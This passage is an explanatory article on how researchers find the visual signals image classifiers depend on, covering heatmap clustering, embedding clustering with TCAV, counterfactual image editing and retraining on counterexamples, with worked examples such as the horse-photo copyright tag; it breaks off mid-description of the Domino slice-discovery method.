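# Finding the visual signals an image classifier uses, by clustering and counterfactual images

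## What it means for a classifier to use a visual signal

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog and cat, benign and malignant, or two hundred species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labeled images instead of following hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match most of the labels. The resulting classifier can be very accurate without its developers knowing which visible properties its answers depend on. These may be properties a person would also use, such as the shape of a beak, or accidents of how the images were collected, such as a marker that one hospital leaves on its X-rays.

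Clustering and counterfactual image generation are two ways to find visible properties that might drive a classifier's output. In clustering, software sorts heatmaps, image patches or the network's internal representations into groups, and a person looks for what the members of each group share. In counterfactual image generation, software edits an image until the classifier's output changes, and a person looks for what the edit altered. A property found either way is a *candidate visual signal* until someone tests whether it drives the output.

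### Scores, embeddings and accuracy

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list at a given layer is the image's *embedding* there (a patch cut from an image has an embedding too). In the usual design, the final layer has one set of weights per class, multiplies the last embedding by them and adds up the products. The sum is the class's *score*. This raw score is a logit, which can be any number, and a fixed formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. With two classes and a single logit, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, 2 to 0.88, 4 to 0.98 and 6 to 0.998. The choice of scale therefore matters when reporting how far an edit moved a score. Adding 2 to the logit raises the probability by 0.38 if the logit was 0, but by less than 0.02 if it was 4.

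Classifiers that depend on very different visual signals can be equally accurate on test images. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, examined two classifiers that detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, one 99.70% accurate and the other 99.17%. They generated faces, altered one property at a time and recorded the classifiers' scores. Changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight could lower the eyeglasses score, and some changes reversed the answer even though the glasses stayed the same. The first classifier, a convolutional network, depended more on local traits that tend to accompany glasses, while the second, a transformer, depended more on global properties such as the surroundings.

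Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so they share its accidental correlations. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created such a correlation by putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures used to train networks to separate the two. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture (guessing gives 0.5). On test pictures with the same 80/20 pattern, the networks reached 0.92. Networks trained without watermarks reached 0.90 on clean pictures, so the networks trained with watermarks looked slightly better. When the watermark was on half the test pictures of each class, the networks trained with watermarks dropped to 0.79.

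### Heatmaps and groups

A *saliency map* is a heatmap of the image regions that most affect a score. *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes many methods for making one, of which Grad-CAM and RISE are typical. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals. It takes the last layer that still has a coarse grid of positions, calculates how fast the class score rises with each of that layer's feature maps, and adds up the maps using those rates as weights, keeping only the positive values. RISE needs only the network's outputs. It covers random parts of the image hundreds or thousands of times, records the score of each covered copy, and adds up the masks using those scores as weights. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high come out bright.

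An attribution map shows which region of an image mattered to the classifier, but not whether the classifier used that region's colour, shape or texture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, whose map highlights the head, mainly the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. The paper's maps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body.

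Even the location a saliency method highlights is uncertain evidence of what the classifier uses. Clark and colleagues ran five saliency methods on their cat and dog networks. Pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance in every case, including in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. Whether the watermark had tracked the class during training or appeared equally often in both classes explained at most 3%. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

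Clustering can be applied to such maps, to embeddings, or to any other data stored as lists of numbers of equal length. The most common algorithm, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of groups, k, first. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes group. No round can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so the algorithm eventually stops, but different starting positions may lead to different groups. It assigns every point to a group, even an outlier. When the points are embeddings, k-means does not use the classifier's score. The groups reflect whatever varies most in the embedding, which can include properties that the final layer gives a weight of zero.

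### Generators and counterfactual images

A *generator* is a model that produces or edits images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The space of possible codes is the generator's *latent space*, and a small step in it usually makes a small, plausible change to the image. Editing a real photograph this way requires a code that reproduces it, which can be found by a search or by an additional network called an encoder. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, and an editor can steer those steps towards a chosen class.

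Neither kind of generator has a separate control for each visible property. Chen and colleagues chose the best-separated latent space they could find for their eyeglasses tests, but adding or removing glasses could still alter the shape of the eyebrows or the shading nearby. An *off-target change* is anything an edit alters besides the intended signal.

A *counterfactual image* is an edited version of an image, meant to differ little from it, to which the classifier responds differently. The idea came to images from tables of data. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard recipe, which Wachter and colleagues introduced to machine learning: search for the input x′ that makes

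L(f(x′), y′) + λR(x′, x)

as small as possible. Here f is the model, y′ the output that the user wants to see, L a penalty for missing it, R a penalty for straying from the original x, and λ the balance between the two. For a loan application with ten entries this works well enough. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 entries, and a search over them tends to end in adversarial changes, which are too small or meaningless for people to notice and still move the score. Generators keep the search among plausible pictures.

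*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method for images that swaps regions between two photographs. Given one picture that a network classifies as a Crested Auklet and another that it classifies as a Red-faced Cormorant, the method looks for the piece of the cormorant that most raises the cormorant score when it replaces a piece of the auklet. For birds, it operates on an embedding arranged as a 7-by-7 grid, so an exhaustive search tries 2,401 pairings of one cell with another. It keeps the best swap and repeats until the network's classification changes, which took an average of 5.3 swaps between similar species and 7.4 between species picked at random. The swaps happen inside the network, so the composite pictures in the paper are illustrations that the classifier never processed.

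The other method removes part of a picture and uses a generator to fill the hole. Earlier work had filled such holes with grey, blur or random colours, which produces a kind of picture absent from the classifier's training data. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, posted 2018, published 2019) instead uses a GAN that continues the surrounding texture, though the end product is still a saliency map. The method searches for the smallest region of the original that keeps the class score high while the GAN fills in everything else. Chang's team also tried searching for the smallest region whose replacement sharply lowers the score, but got more artefacts. They suspected that this search was too easy, because a picture can move towards any of the 999 other classes.

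Transplanting a beak changes colour, shape and texture all at once, and in-filling a region removes all three, so neither method isolates one visible property. Later methods edit the whole image, using GANs from about 2019 and diffusion models from about 2022.

### Three questions about a signal

After one of these tools proposes a signal, three questions remain, and answering one does not answer the others.

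1. Does the signal differ between the classes in the data?
2. Does the classifier's score change when the signal alone is changed?
3. Does the signal have a real connection to the label in the world?

A classifier *uses* a signal if changing only that signal changes the classifier's output. The watermark on the dog pictures differs between the classes, and the networks used it even though it has nothing to do with dogs. It is a *shortcut*, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

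A signal can also be present in the data without the classifier using it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a simple linear model to records of 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but leaving out body mass index. They then calculated how much credit each feature deserved in two ways. The calculation that intervenes on the features gave body mass index no credit, while the one that follows correlations in the data gave it some. They defend both calculations for different purposes. The correlational one recovered more of the relevant genes in a simulated study of drug response, where the aim was to understand the biology and the particular model hardly mattered. Only the interventional one is suitable for determining whether a model uses a signal.

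Conversely, a signal that carries no information about the class can still help a classifier. Statisticians call such a signal a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that the best possible classifier may have to depend on a watermark spread evenly over cats and dogs, because it can do better by cancelling out the watermark where it overlaps the animal.

The three questions call for different evidence. Counting how often a signal appears in labelled images is enough to show that it differs between classes. Showing that the classifier uses the signal requires editing the signal in an image and checking whether the classifier's output changes. Whether the signal has a real connection to a disease is a medical question that image editing can't settle.

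### Measuring the effect of an edit

The *effect* of an edit is the average, over a set of n images, of score(edited image) minus score(original image):

effect = (1/n) Σ [f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

A change measured on one image is a *local* finding, and an average over a class or dataset is a *global* one. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a closely related measure as the average score when someone sets a concept to "present" in every image, minus the average when someone sets it to "absent". Medical statisticians call this the average treatment effect. It differs from a comparison between images that already contain the concept and images that don't. In street photographs, cars and bicycles often appear together, so pictures with cars will have higher bicycle scores than pictures without, even if removing the cars doesn't change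 the classifier's bicycle score.

A classifier can use a signal even if editing that signal has an average effect of zero. For example, an edit might add 4 to the score in half the images and subtract 4 in the other half, so the spread of the changes is worth reporting along with the average. The minimum change that counts as use is a convention. The eyeglasses study used a threshold of a 40% drop in the logit.

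### Two signals that travel together

A small example shows how both families of tools can identify the wrong signal. Let every image contain two signals, a and b, each either +1 or −1. For each signal, the two values are equally common, and the signals agree in 90% of images. The classifier outputs the score 2a, so it does not use b.

| Share of images | a | b | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
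| 45% | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 5% | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5% | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 45% | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Among images with b = +1, nine in ten score 2 and one in ten scores −2, for an average of 1.6. Among images with b = −1, the average is −1.6. The averages differ by 3.2 even though b has no influence on the score. An exact edit, which flips only b, leaves every image's score unchanged.

Suppose we cluster the images by their last embedding, which is just the pair (a, b), and the final layer gives a weight of 2 to a and 0 to b. With k = 2, k-means can split the images by a or by b, and the two splits tie exactly, with an average squared distance to the cluster centre of 0.36. Under either split, at least 90% of the images in the high-scoring group have b = +1. A person describing that group would mention b, and might mention nothing else if b were a bright background and a were a faint texture.

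A careless edit is just as misleading. Suppose an editor is applied to images where both signals are −1. It is meant to raise only b, but it also raises a half the time because it learned from data in which the two nearly always go together. When a stays the same, the score does not change. When a rises too, the score goes from −2 to 2. The average change is 2, so anyone who believed that the edit altered only b would conclude that the classifier uses b. Comparison with placebo edits, which are of the same kind and size but leave b alone, would reveal general damage from the editing but might miss a partner signal that changes only when b does. Sorting the images by a would expose the mistake, since images with the same a have the same score whatever b is, but someone would first have to think of a.

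Goyal and colleagues, in their work on causal concept effects, ran nearly this experiment on a real network. Each picture contained one bar, whose orientation set the class and whose colour was the candidate signal. When 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green, recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so the effect of colour was 0. TCAV, which scores concepts from correlations in the embedding, gave colour a score of 1.0. When the correlation rose to 99%, the network did use colour. The true effect was then 0.58 out of a maximum of 1, while the plain difference in scores between red and green pictures was 1.00.

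They then repeated the measurement with edits from a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, to see how close it came to exact recolouring. Generating new pairs of pictures that differed in colour gave an effect of 0.59, almost exactly right. Re-creating existing test pictures in the other colour gave 0.30. In a further dataset, where 99% of horizontal bars and half of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was 0.39, but re-creating existing pictures gave 0.04, which would have wrongly suggested that the network did not use colour.

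## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: clustering heatmaps

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. Computer-vision researchers used it for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a small copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner, because they come from the same horse-themed picture archive. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that one classifier recognised horses partly by this tag. The paper also introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps so that people don't have to study them one by one.

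The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than the neural network. It describes small patches of a greyscale image by their edges, summarises how these descriptions differ from 256 typical ones, and computes a weighted sum of the results for each class. It does this for the whole image and again for seven smaller areas, so a score can depend on where a pattern appears.

Lapuschkin's team compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier scores images of a class above other images. Over all 20 classes, the network reached 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. For sheep, the scores were 74.0% and 49.6%, but by this measure the two were about equally good at recognising horses, with 81.6% and 80.5%.

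### Dividing a score among the pixels

SpRAy starts from heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP treats the score as a quantity to divide among the pixels. It begins at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit's share of the score is its relevance, R, and the unit passes this on to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

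Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the activation of i times the weight between them. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score. Positive values are evidence for the class, and negative values are evidence against it.

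A Fisher vector classifier has no weighted connections from single pixels, so LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the patch, which makes the heatmaps coarser. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, checked that the heatmaps were still informative by scrambling image regions in order of relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled them in random order. On boat pictures, most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the water below the boat, whereas the neural network's lay on the boat.

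People had noticed the horse tag in such heatmaps before SpRAy existed, so the horse photographs test whether clustering can recover a known signal.

### From heatmaps to clusters

Lapuschkin's team analysed the test photographs of each class separately. They computed a heatmap for every photograph and shrank it to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This reduced every heatmap to 400 numbers, whatever the photograph's shape. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

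Next they built a similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a point linked to the k heatmaps most similar to it (its k nearest neighbours). They set k = log(n) for n images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images using the natural logarithm. Heatmaps that are bright in the same places form densely linked groups, with few links between groups.

Spectral clustering finds these groups using a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each point's number of links on its diagonal. If we assign a number to each point, we can use L to compute the sum of the squared differences across all the links. This sum is 0 when every point has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, the sum is also 0 when the points within each piece share a number, so L has a second eigenvalue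 of 0. A few links between the pieces raise that eigenvalue slightly. The number of eigenvalues at or near 0 therefore indicates the number of groups, and a sudden jump to larger values, called the eigengap, shows where to stop counting.

Suppose six heatmaps form two triangles with no link between them. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, so the method still indicates two groups. An ordinary algorithm such as k-means can then sort the points, using the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues. (Lapuschkin's team used a normalised form of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

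For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The team inspected four groups:

- heat on the horse and rider
- heat on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- heat on the tag in portrait-format photographs
- heat on the tag in landscape-format photographs

The tag probably produced two groups because the common grid puts it in different cells depending on the photograph's shape.

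The team also clustered the photographs themselves and the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. So the separate tag groups came from how the Fisher vector classifier scored the photographs, and could not be found from the photographs alone.

The eigenvalues also helped the team decide which classes to inspect first. A low second eigenvalue means the heatmaps separate easily into clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses had the lowest of all 20 classes, followed by boats. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy with a score for how well the clusters separate and used it to rate classes and clusters automatically, but a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

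### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

The clusters suggested that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, and editing photographs showed that it did. When Lapuschkin's team erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The heat in the corner of the heatmap disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Erasing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. The team then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier detected a horse in the picture with the tag, but not in the original.

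Both edits alter only a small patch of the picture, so another explanation is unlikely. However, the paper illustrates these findings with individual pictures, not an average over all the tagged photographs. The car also stood on grass, a common background for horses, so the tag might not have been enough in a street scene.

Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horse photographs with a tag than of those without one, while the neural network recognised similar shares of both. Nobody edited these photographs, so something else that accompanies the tag could have contributed to the difference.

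Such a comparison can be misleading. Both classifiers did better on horse photographs with hurdles, but not necessarily because of the hurdles. Those photographs often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and both classifiers did better on horses with tall, narrow outlines. The neural network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees, and dark on the hurdle. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were bright on the hurdle, which makes hurdles a plausible signal for that classifier. Erasing the hurdles, as the team did with the tag, would test this.

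### The borders of aeroplane photographs

SpRAy's main discovery was a pattern in the neural network's heatmaps that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded each photograph by copying its edge pixels outwards. For aeroplanes, the eigenvalues computed from the heatmaps had several large gaps, and one small cluster of heatmaps had its heat along the top and bottom borders. In these photographs the padding was mostly plain blue sky.

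They tested the candidate by preparing all the aeroplane photographs in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it to a square, and padding it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Each alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. The drop with noise is weak evidence on its own, because noisy borders were absent from the training images and could lower the score for other reasons. The comparison between the two plain colours is more informative. Sky blue lowered the score much less than a random colour, although both filled the same area just as evenly. The random colour works much like a placebo edit, so the difference suggests that the border's colour mattered as well as its smoothness.

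The team then repeated the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Plain padding in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score compared with noisy or mirrored borders. The effect was larger in about 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding above and below, than in about 900 portrait photographs, which need it at the sides. These averages show that the network used the border across many photographs, although its heatmaps indicate that it relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

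### What heatmap clustering misses

The tag and the padding were easy to find because each stays in roughly the same place. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so two heatmaps that highlight the same kind of object look different if the object has moved. If the tag were pasted at random positions, its heatmaps would end up in many different groups. The method therefore works better on images with a fixed layout. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied nearly the same steps to brain scans, where the anatomy varies much less in position than horses do in photographs.

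Rare signals are also hard to find. With k = 7, a signal that occurs in only seven images can't form a separate piece of the graph, because each of those images has only six others like it and must also link to an image without the signal. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets with very small minority groups and found that it performed poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex features.

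A third weakness is that when a signal overlaps the object, as with the woodpecker's head, the heatmap shows where the signal is but not what it is. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to size, position and colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent.

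They give an example from microscope images of rat ovaries. The task is to tell primordial follicles, which have a single flat layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, from growing follicles, which have more layers. Growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a classifier that used only size would be right 82% of the time. Its heatmaps could be bright on the follicle, just like those of a classifier that used the cell layers.

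### Eyeglasses: clusters compared with edits

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied SpRAy to eyeglasses in their January 2026 study. Their own method, Detect, edits images made by StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent space has 9,088 separate controls, called channels. Detect works in four steps:

1. Generate a random face and calculate how fast the eyeglasses logit changes with each channel, averaged over ten slightly noisy versions of the code.
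2. Keep the most sensitive channels, 15 from each layer that controls coarse or medium-sized properties and 5 from each layer that controls fine detail.
3. Change one channel at a time by a fixed amount, in the direction that should make the classifier less confident, and keep the edits that lower its confidence by more than 40%.
4. Show the original, the edited face and a map of the difference to a vision-language model, which judges whether the glasses changed. A majority vote over several faces decides whether the channel counts as relevant to the task or spurious.

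The team ran this on 88 random faces for each of the two classifiers. They counted only channels that mattered for more than one face.

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influential edits judged relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edits judged spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Spurious share of these edits | 21% | 67% |

Most of the difference in the last row comes from the relevant edits, since the convolutional network had six times as many as the transformer. The numbers of spurious edits are much closer. The spurious signals included face width and exposure for the transformer, and clothing and frame style for the convolutional network. Counting frame style as spurious is debatable, because the frames are part of the glasses.

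For the comparison, Chen's team wrote their own version of SpRAy, since they had no official code, and applied it to test photographs of people wearing glasses. The eigengap suggested nine clusters, but a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous cloud. In many clusters the heat lay around the glasses, and the team could not tell whether it came from the glasses or from something that accompanies them, such as the eyebrows just above. They concluded that SpRAy does not reliably identify shortcuts that occur together with features of the class.

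That conclusion fits how SpRAy works, but the comparison is a weak measure of how much better Detect is. Nobody had planted a known shortcut in the classifiers, so neither method could be scored against a correct answer. The team judged SpRAy by looking at its clusters, and ran it on real photographs while Detect used generated ones.

Detect can find only signals that the generator can vary, so it could easily miss a copyright tag that was rare or absent in the generator's training images. Its edits also make unintended changes. When an edit clearly changes the glasses, the method counts the edit as relevant and ignores smaller changes nearby, even though one of these might have affected the score.

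### Retraining on counterexamples

Bender's team used edited images to correct classifiers as well as to examine them. In their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a diffusion model edits a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", which can be a person or another program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has, the edited image gets the new label, but if only a shortcut has changed, the image keeps its original label and becomes a counterexample. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

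In one experiment, the team planted a version of the horse tag by pasting a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of celebrity photographs and making its opacity depend strongly on whether the person was smiling. They measured accuracy separately in four groups (smiling or not, with or without the tag) and took the average. A classifier that used only the tag would be right in two groups and wrong in the other two, for an average of 50%. Before retraining, the classifier scored 51.3%. In the paper's example, the edit that reversed the classifier's answer changed the tag before retraining and the facial expression afterwards.

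The team ran the same kind of test on four other datasets and compared their method with five alternatives.

| Task | Shortcut | Original | Best alternative | Retrained on counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's scanner and stain | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
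| Type of follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The gain on follicles is notable because heatmaps can't separate size from the object itself. In most of the experiments, though, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and such a network is rarely available in practice. On the squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance performance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgements and not merely from having more images.

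The choice of image editor mattered just as much. With an earlier diffusion method called ACE, accuracy on smiling rose to 79.4%, almost the same as with the team's preferred editor. Accuracy on the squares and the cancer images did not improve. The team attributes such failures to editors that favour signals that cover few pixels, stop before the answer changes, or keep producing similar edits.

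In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender, who both worked on the method, again found it the most consistent of those they compared. Most of the other methods require group labels that identify which training images contain the shortcut, so they ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They concluded that this requirement is a serious obstacle, because labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible and SpRAy is not a reliable substitute.

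## Natural photographs and liver tissue: clustering embeddings

Clustering heatmaps works poorly when a signal appears in different places in different pictures. Clustering embeddings largely avoids this problem. If software cuts a wheel out of each of two car photographs and runs both cutouts through a network, the two embeddings will usually be close together, wherever the wheels were. A person can also look at the cutouts and see what they share. But connecting a cluster to the classifier's output takes a further step.

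### Pieces of photographs

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE and applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran these steps for each of 100 randomly chosen classes:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour. This gives 7,250 segments, from small textures to whole objects.
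2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the remaining area with grey, and record the embedding at a late layer called mixed_8.
3. Group the embeddings into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that have very few members or come from only a few photographs.
5. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score, which estimates its importance to the class.

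Step 4 removes clusters that are not typical of the class. For example, if a single photograph of a police van has a lot of grass, its grass segments can form their own cluster.

Asphalt, on the other hand, appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a proper cluster, but by TCAV score the van's tyres and the police logo were important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Ghorbani's team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they checked.

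About 30 people also judged whether ACE's clusters were coherent. In one test, they looked at sets of six image segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In another test, they compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

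Participants agreed less about what the clusters showed. When they described each cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A person and a face are different candidate signals, and testing them would require different edits. A cluster's coherence also doesn't indicate whether the classifier uses the signal, since asphalt can form as coherent a cluster as the police logo.

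### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017) designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for concepts, such as stripes, that a person illustrates with example pictures. ACE uses the segments of a cluster as the examples.

A linear classifier learns to separate the embeddings of the examples from those of random pictures. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. For each image x of the class, TCAV computes how fast the class score would rise if the embedding moved in that direction:

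S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the embedding at the chosen layer, h maps that embedding to the class's logit, and ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the embedding. If ∇h is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. It depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1.0, while one with a large positive effect on 60% of the images scores 0.6.

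Even a random set of pictures produces some direction v. Kim's team therefore repeated the calculation, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer of a network called GoogLeNet, they used this test to reject the dots concept, which had scored high for the zebra class.

They also tried TCAV on a problem with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different rates of wrong captions. To see what each network depended on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks depended mainly on the picture, however reliable the captions were. For cucumbers, some depended on the picture and others on the caption. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people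 used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kim's team could easily separate captions from pictures by making examples of each without the other, but an ACE cluster contains whatever occurs together in the photographs. In the earlier example with signals a and b, the classifier's score was 2a, so its gradient is (2, 0). The average embedding is (0, 0) for all images and (0.8, 1) for those with b = +1. If v points from the first average to the second, S is about 1.25 for every image, and b gets a perfect TCAV score of 1.0 although the classifier does not use it. A well-trained linear classifier would find a direction closer to (0, 1), but S would still be positive for every image if that direction had even a small positive a component. Repeating the calculation with new random pictures doesn't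 help, because a and b remain correlated.

### Adding and deleting clusters

Ghorbani's team also cut 1,000 validation photographs into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar cluster, and then added or deleted the segments one cluster at a time. Adding only the five highest-scoring clusters brought accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. Deleting those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. For comparison, the team also deleted clusters in random order and in reverse order of importance.

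These tests are better evidence than the TCAV score alone because they measure how the network responds to an altered picture. But deleting a segment removes its colour, shape and texture together. Random deletion is a partial placebo edit, because it matches the number of clusters deleted but not their area. The largest segments can contain most of an object, and deleting an object would lower the score however the network recognises it.

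In a further test, the team made 100 images per class by pasting segments from the class's four highest-scoring clusters at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Pieces of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", and pieces of jersey appeared to be enough for "basketball". So the network can recognise many classes without the normal arrangement of parts, though it may still use that arrangement in ordinary photographs.

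### Layer, distance and number of clusters

The candidate signals also depend on choices unrelated to the classifier's decision. Ghorbani's team chose the mixed_8 layer after comparing several, because earlier layers are better at grouping colours and textures and later ones at grouping objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, also takes 50 photographs and cuts them at the same three sizes, but by default it uses the mixed4c layer and 10 clusters. The two sets of defaults could therefore produce different lists of signals.

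*Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) gives each layer an adjustable weight because low-level similarity may matter more for finding anomalies in medical images, and high-level similarity for recognising scenes. The paper adds that people need not agree with the network about which images are similar.

According to *MEME* (2020), a small number of clusters should give coarse concepts and a large number fine ones. But adding clusters does not always reveal more. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) grouped the activations of individual neurons and used five clusters because larger numbers mostly repeated the same labels and gave lower scores. ACE produced three separate clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny) with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani's team could not tell whether the network treats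 these surfaces differently or whether the three clusters should be one.

The effect of the distance measure is harder to notice. Suppose we double one number in the last embedding and halve the weights that the final layer gives it. Every score stays the same, but distances between embeddings change, so k-means may form different groups. In the example with a and b, doubling b breaks the tie in favour of the split by b, even though b still has no effect on the score.

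### Photographs that a classifier gets wrong

An investigator can start with the classifier's errors instead of a class. A *slice* is a group of images that share some property, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by the chest drain, a tube used in treatment. Such a classifier often misses patients who have no drain.

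Their method, also called Domino, represents each image by an embedding z from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each image belonged to one of several hidden slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ each have their own probabilities. The fitting procedure makes this quantity as large as possible:

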